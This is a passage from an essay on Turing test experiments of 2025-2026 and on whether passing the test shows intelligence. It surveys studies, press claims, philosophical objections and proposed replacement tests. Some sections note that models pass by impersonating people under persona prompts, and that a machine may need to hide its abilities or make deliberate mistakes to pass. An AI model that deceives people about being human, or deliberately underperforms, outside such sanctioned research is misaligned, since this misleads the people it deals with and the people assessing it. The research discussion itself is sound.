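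Machines did badly in two other tests from 2026, which either had better-informed judges or found that familiarity with AI helped. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) put people and programs in three-minute group chats of four. Thirteen of the 17 people worked or studied in computing, and the human judges' overall accuracy was 72%. But the programs were small open models that sent far more messages than the humans did, and their messages were more than three times as long, so recognizing them didn't require expertise.

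*Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested speech. Listeners heard recorded conversations, usually under a minute long, and judged whether one of the speakers was a machine. They judged nine voice systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. The content of the systems' speech was mostly fine, but their rhythm, intonation and emotion gave them away. Listeners who knew AI best were right 79% of the time, and those who knew it least were right 64% of the time. *Human or Machine?* concludes that no system passed, although the best one would have passed under the 30 per cent rule.

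### The headlines of 2025 and 2026

The March 2025 preprint had already claimed "the first empirical evidence" of a pass in a standard three-party test. By the end of October that year, according to the references in Temtsin and colleagues, *Nature* had published an article headed "AI language models killed the Turing test", and *Communications of the ACM* had published one on why it was time to "sunset" the test.

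When PNAS published the paper in May 2026, UC San Diego announced that the study "unveils the first empirical evidence" that a modern AI can pass the Turing test. The 73% figure in the announcement came from games reported in the 2025 preprint, played by a model that OpenAI had since withdrawn. Only the 15-minute experiment was new. The university also called the study the first to test language models rigorously by Turing's method, though the PNAS paper cites two earlier three-party tests of language models, including the one in New Zealand, in which judges correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

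### What nobody has settled

Jones and Bergen list several harder versions of the test that they have not run, including one with experts in AI or psychology as judges and another lasting an hour or more. The Finnish games took 30 to 100 minutes, but each participant answered questions as well as asking them, and the typical judge asked the witnesses only five questions.

The San Diego experiments also didn't reward accuracy. Judges received the same pay or course credit whether they were right or wrong. Li and colleagues, by contrast, gave listeners points and a place on a leaderboard. In the all-human rounds of their game, Wellyanto and colleagues paid judges $5 for picking the right person and impersonators $10 for fooling the judge. A three-party test of a strong model, with cash rewards for accuracy and feedback after every game, would show whether judges can learn to stop mistaking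 signs of a human for signs of a machine, and vice versa.

A well-known bet requires a test closer to these harder versions. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three humans for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people. None of the experiments described here meets those terms, so none decides the bet.

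## Whether passing shows intelligence

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate shows that people often took it for a person in a short chat. That is evidence of intelligence only if a further argument holds. Turing sketched that argument in 1950, but announcements that an AI has passed usually leave it out.

### The argument from conversation

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Judges cannot tell the machine from a person in conversation.
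2. Conversation can probe almost any intellectual ability.
3. The judges do probe those abilities.
4. Conversation of this kind is our ground for calling other people intelligent.

If all four hold, we have no better ground for denying that the machine is intelligent than for denying it of a person.

Turing supported the claim about the reach of conversation with sample questions ranging from sums and chess to sonnets. He made the comparison with other people in his reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, the neurosurgeon who later joined him in the BBC discussion. *Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025) recounts Jefferson's 1949 warning against "anthropomorphizing the machine". Jefferson also held that a machine could equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks. People instead follow a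 "polite convention" that everyone thinks, and he saw no reason to withhold it from a machine that could converse as well as they do.

Two well-known thought experiments challenge the claim that passing proves intelligence, without disputing that a machine could pass. John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Ned Block imagined a machine that finds each reply in a vast table of possible conversations. Searle and Block argued that these systems would pass without understanding the conversation. Nobody could build Block's table, because even five minutes of typing allows far too many conversations to store. His example shows that passing doesn't guarantee intelligence, but passing could still be good evidence of it. The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* makes this weaker claim,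 and adds that failing is not good evidence that a system lacks intelligence. The weaker claim seems to merit more attention than the claim of proof, because it depends on how easily an unintelligent system could pass under the conditions people have actually used, which can be investigated.

Rapaport describes the disagreement as three claims that cannot all be true: whatever passes the Turing test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models are "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability and do not think. He would weaken the first claim to hold only that judges will *take* whatever passes to be intelligent, and he argues that this matters more in practice than what intelligence really is. He also points out that calling a model a word predictor settles very little about whether it thinks, since a brain could just as well be called a system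 for firing neurons. That is a good reply to the parrot argument, but the weakened claim no longer works as a reply to Turing's critics, because people took ELIZA to be intelligent too.

### Mitchell's essay

The main recent case against inferring intelligence from a pass is *The Turing Test and Our Shifting Conceptions of Intelligence*, an August 2024 essay in *Science* by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. She writes that Turing meant the imitation game as a thought experiment, and that whether a machine has passed it depends on which version one has in mind. She told *Communications of the ACM* for its article *Beyond Turing* that people had taken the idea "too literally" and "glibly" credited language models with a pass they hadn't achieved.

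Mitchell argues that a pass in a short game with untrained judges may measure the judges' gullibility more than anything about the machine. Her statement that no machine had passed a long three-party test with expert judges was true in August 2024, and later work has tested only part of it. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa have since passed in the three-party format, and GPT-5 and LLaMa have passed 15-minute tests, which are longer than usual but still not long. The judges were laypeople, so her point about expert judges stands.

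Her other objections would apply even to a machine that passed the strictest version. People once thought that playing chess at the highest level required general intelligence. Then in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Chess had looked like a good sign of intelligence because the people who played it well were intelligent in other ways. Fluent conversation may also be an ability that comes with general intelligence in people but that a machine can achieve in another way.

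Mitchell supports this with the work of Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, who has found that the brain networks for producing and understanding language are largely separate from those for reasoning. In brain scans, the language areas respond strongly to sentences and hardly at all to arithmetic or logic problems. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still do sums and play chess. So fluency and thought are different abilities, but because most adults have both, we get used to inferring one from the other. *AI and its consequences for the written word* describes this habit as an inversion of the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér's line "what is dimly said is dimly thought", since we assume that clear writing comes from clear thinking.

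Fedorenko's findings are about human brains and don't show that a fluent language model can't reason. But they undermine the assumption that a machine that talks well has the other abilities of people who talk well. We have a lifetime's experience of what else articulate people can do, but we had no such experience of language models when they began to talk well.

A defender of Turing could accept all of this and reply that Turing never meant the judge to test fluency. The examiner in the sonnet dialogue keeps asking about the meaning of a comparison, and a program that was only fluent should fail. This is the strongest answer to Mitchell, if judges behave like that examiner.

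### What the judges asked

Judges mostly don't test knowledge or reasoning. They asked about either in only 12% of the five-minute San Diego games, even counting questions about current events. According to Jones and Bergen, 27% of the reasons judges gave for their verdicts concerned the witness's writing style, and 23% concerned the flow of the exchange.

When knowledge did come up, judges counted it against the witness who had it. Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, as when a judge noticed that someone "didn't know something that any AI should know". Turing had foreseen a small version of this problem, in which a machine makes deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to pass as human. The problem now covers almost everything one could look up. A judge who gets an excellent answer to a hard question can infer that the witness is probably the machine,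 so a machine that displays its intelligence is likely to lose.

The largest collection of imitation experiments suggests that it matters a good deal whether judges can ask questions. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. People and AI systems captioned images, associated words, held conversations and did three visual tasks, such as naming the main colour in a picture. Judges then saw the results and said which came from machines. The study's 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, reports that judges who read finished conversations recognised the machine's contributions only 47% of the time, while judges who questioned GPT-3.5 and a person live identified both correctly every time.

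Probing for intelligence doesn't explain all of that difference. GPT-3.5 sometimes said it was an AI when the questions became personal or unsafe, and the human witnesses typed on phones, which changed the length and rhythm of their messages. In a follow-up with a Llama model whose safeguards the researchers had disabled, the judges were no longer always right, though they did better as the exchanges went on. Zhang and colleagues also tried 33 AI experts as judges of the language tasks. The experts were better than other people at recognising machine-written answers, but not human-written ones. Because they were reading finished answers, this result doesn't fill the gap that Mitchell pointed out.

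A machine's win rate can overstate how hard it is to tell from a person. Zhao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a judge might fail: the machine's text may contain nothing that gives it away, in which case no judge could do better than chance, or it may contain signs that the judge misses. Only in the first case would the machine's answers be equivalent to a person's. In their experiments the signs were there, since GPT-5, acting as judge, found them more reliably than people did. GPT-4 had been a worse judge than people. Asked to pick out the human answer, it was wrong more often than right, apparently because it took longer answers for human ones. Whether a text is "indistinguishable" therefore depends on who is judging it.

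### Imitation and ability

If passing were a good sign of intelligence, more capable systems should be better at it. In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues conclude that skill at imitation hardly correlates with the usual measures of AI performance. This is probably right, but they make the comparison directly only for image captions, using standard scores that reward a caption for resembling those people have written. A model called GIT, for example, had a higher caption score than one called BLIP but was worse at passing for human. Caption scores are far from a measure of intelligence, and most of the systems in the study are now old.

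In the San Diego study, the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model any better at reasoning. Without personas, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges, though nobody thinks ELIZA, a script from the 1960s, is nearly as intelligent as GPT-4.5.

Jones and Bergen reject the suggestion that a persona is just a trick. They argue that a model can fail for superficial reasons but can't succeed through tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. This is fair, since an ELIZA that used slang and left out full stops would presumably still lose. Passing therefore requires real skill at conversation, but only at casual conversation with strangers, and the personas were written to avoid showing much else.

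There is now a lot of evidence that models can reason, but it comes from outside the Turing test. Models have solved open problems in mathematics, as even Marcus acknowledges in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who people think wrote it. In 2024 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, told Communications of the ACM that language models were "100% about memorization" and had "no intelligence". Whatever one thinks of the second claim, the mathematical results contradict the first, because the models could not have memorised solutions that didn't yet exist.

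A machine can do well in the imitation game without showing that it can reason, and one that reasons very well may do badly unless it hides this ability. Jones and Bergen explain both observations by suggesting that the Turing test measures humanlikeness, and that intelligence matters only to the extent that judges use it to tell people from machines. In 1950, intelligence must have seemed the main thing a machine would lack. Once computers had become good at logic and calculation, judges turned to personality and humour, and they may turn to something else as they get used to machines that have those. On this view, the test can still reveal people's assumptions or how easily a machine could impersonate someone. Jones and Bergen accept that it may bear on intelligence, but they would weigh it with other evidence. Warwick and Shah, although they are confident in the 2014 result, also deny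 that a pass means human-level intelligence.

### Whether the standards have moved

The Turing test was the famous goal of AI for decades, and its dismissal as soon as machines passed it raises the suspicion that people changed the standard because machines had met it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* argues that if someone took today's systems back to 1995, most people there would call them intelligent. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever a machine gains an ability we associate with "real intelligence", we reclassify that ability as mechanical. Chess lost its standing as a sign of intelligence after Deep Blue, and GPT-4.5's passing of the Turing test "barely made the news".

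One way to tell whether critics have moved a standard or corrected it is to check when they raised their objection. Searle and Block made theirs around 1980, when no program was close to passing. Mitchell asked for expert judges and longer games before GPT-4.5 existed, and explained in the same essay why fluency wouldn't be enough. Critics who don't accept the San Diego results as proof of intelligence haven't changed their position to avoid them. It was also reasonable to think less of chess as a test of intelligence after 1997, because Deep Blue had shown that a machine could win without being good at anything else, which nobody could have known for certain beforehand.

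The complaint has more force against anyone who would explain away each new success in the same manner. The explanation worked for Deep Blue because it could only play chess. It works less well for a model that converses, writes software and proves theorems, since at some point a long enough list of "narrow" abilities is simply what people meant by a general one. This is roughly the argument of Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment that *Nature* published in February. Their answer is yes. (One of the four is Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist at UC San Diego, who is not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test experiments.)

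According to Johnson's summary for the university, they rejected several requirements that individual people would fail, such as freedom from error or mastery of every field. They also argued that lacking a body doesn't count against a machine, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They then sorted the evidence into three levels by how demanding it is. The least demanding is adequate conversation, which they called the Turing-test level. Next come expert achievements such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, followed by revolutionary discoveries that very few humans make. They held that the best language models had reached the first two levels. Passing the Turing test is thus the weakest part of the case, even for people who think the machines are intelligent.

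Marcus replies that good performance on individual tasks, including solving open mathematical problems, is not intelligence as such. He accuses Chen and colleagues of redefining artificial general intelligence, which has long meant a machine with the breadth and flexibility of a human mind, so that current models qualify. He is right that no single task can settle the matter, but Chen and colleagues were arguing from many tasks, and it would help to know which further tasks would change his mind. Some critics add that the comparison with people is unfair, because we built these systems and know that they work by predicting text. But knowing how engineers trained a model isn't the same as knowing how it solves a problem. Leon Bergen says of the present systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

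### What might replace the test

By August 2026 Mitchell was describing AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means, and saying that we lack adequate methods for measuring it. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they too can't take a subject's behaviour at face value. The standard cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. He was watching for small, unintended movements in the people who questioned him, and he failed when they didn't know the answer. Simply watching him perform wouldn't have revealed this. An experimenter discovered it by varying the conditions, which a judge in a five-minute chat has little chance to do. If the intelligence is alien, it is also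 odd to test it by how human it seems, and Chen and colleagues, who also use the word "alien", could agree with Mitchell about that.

Pantsar objects mainly to the test's use of deception. He argues that Turing wanted to avoid failing to recognise an intelligent machine, and that a good test should also avoid crediting an unintelligent one. He proposes that an AI join an existing community of people who interact regularly and don't know they are part of a test. It passes if, after enough contact, they can't identify it as a computer. Its developers should have aimed to make it intelligent, without training it to impersonate anyone. This test would remove the artificial small talk and could last months instead of minutes. But the machine would still have to go unnoticed, and members of a mathematics forum would soon identify one that could prove anything overnight.

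The most radical proposal drops the comparison with people altogether. *The next Turing tests*, an article by José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues published in *Science* in August 2026, proposes asking whether a system's particular strengths and weaknesses suit its intended role, whether people who work with it become more capable or lose their skills, and whether its use benefits society as a whole. CHIA, the Cambridge research centre where one of the seven teaches, summarises the article in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026). These questions are worth asking before a school or hospital adopts an AI system, but the answers don't show whether the system is intelligent, since a decent spellchecker might do well on all three.
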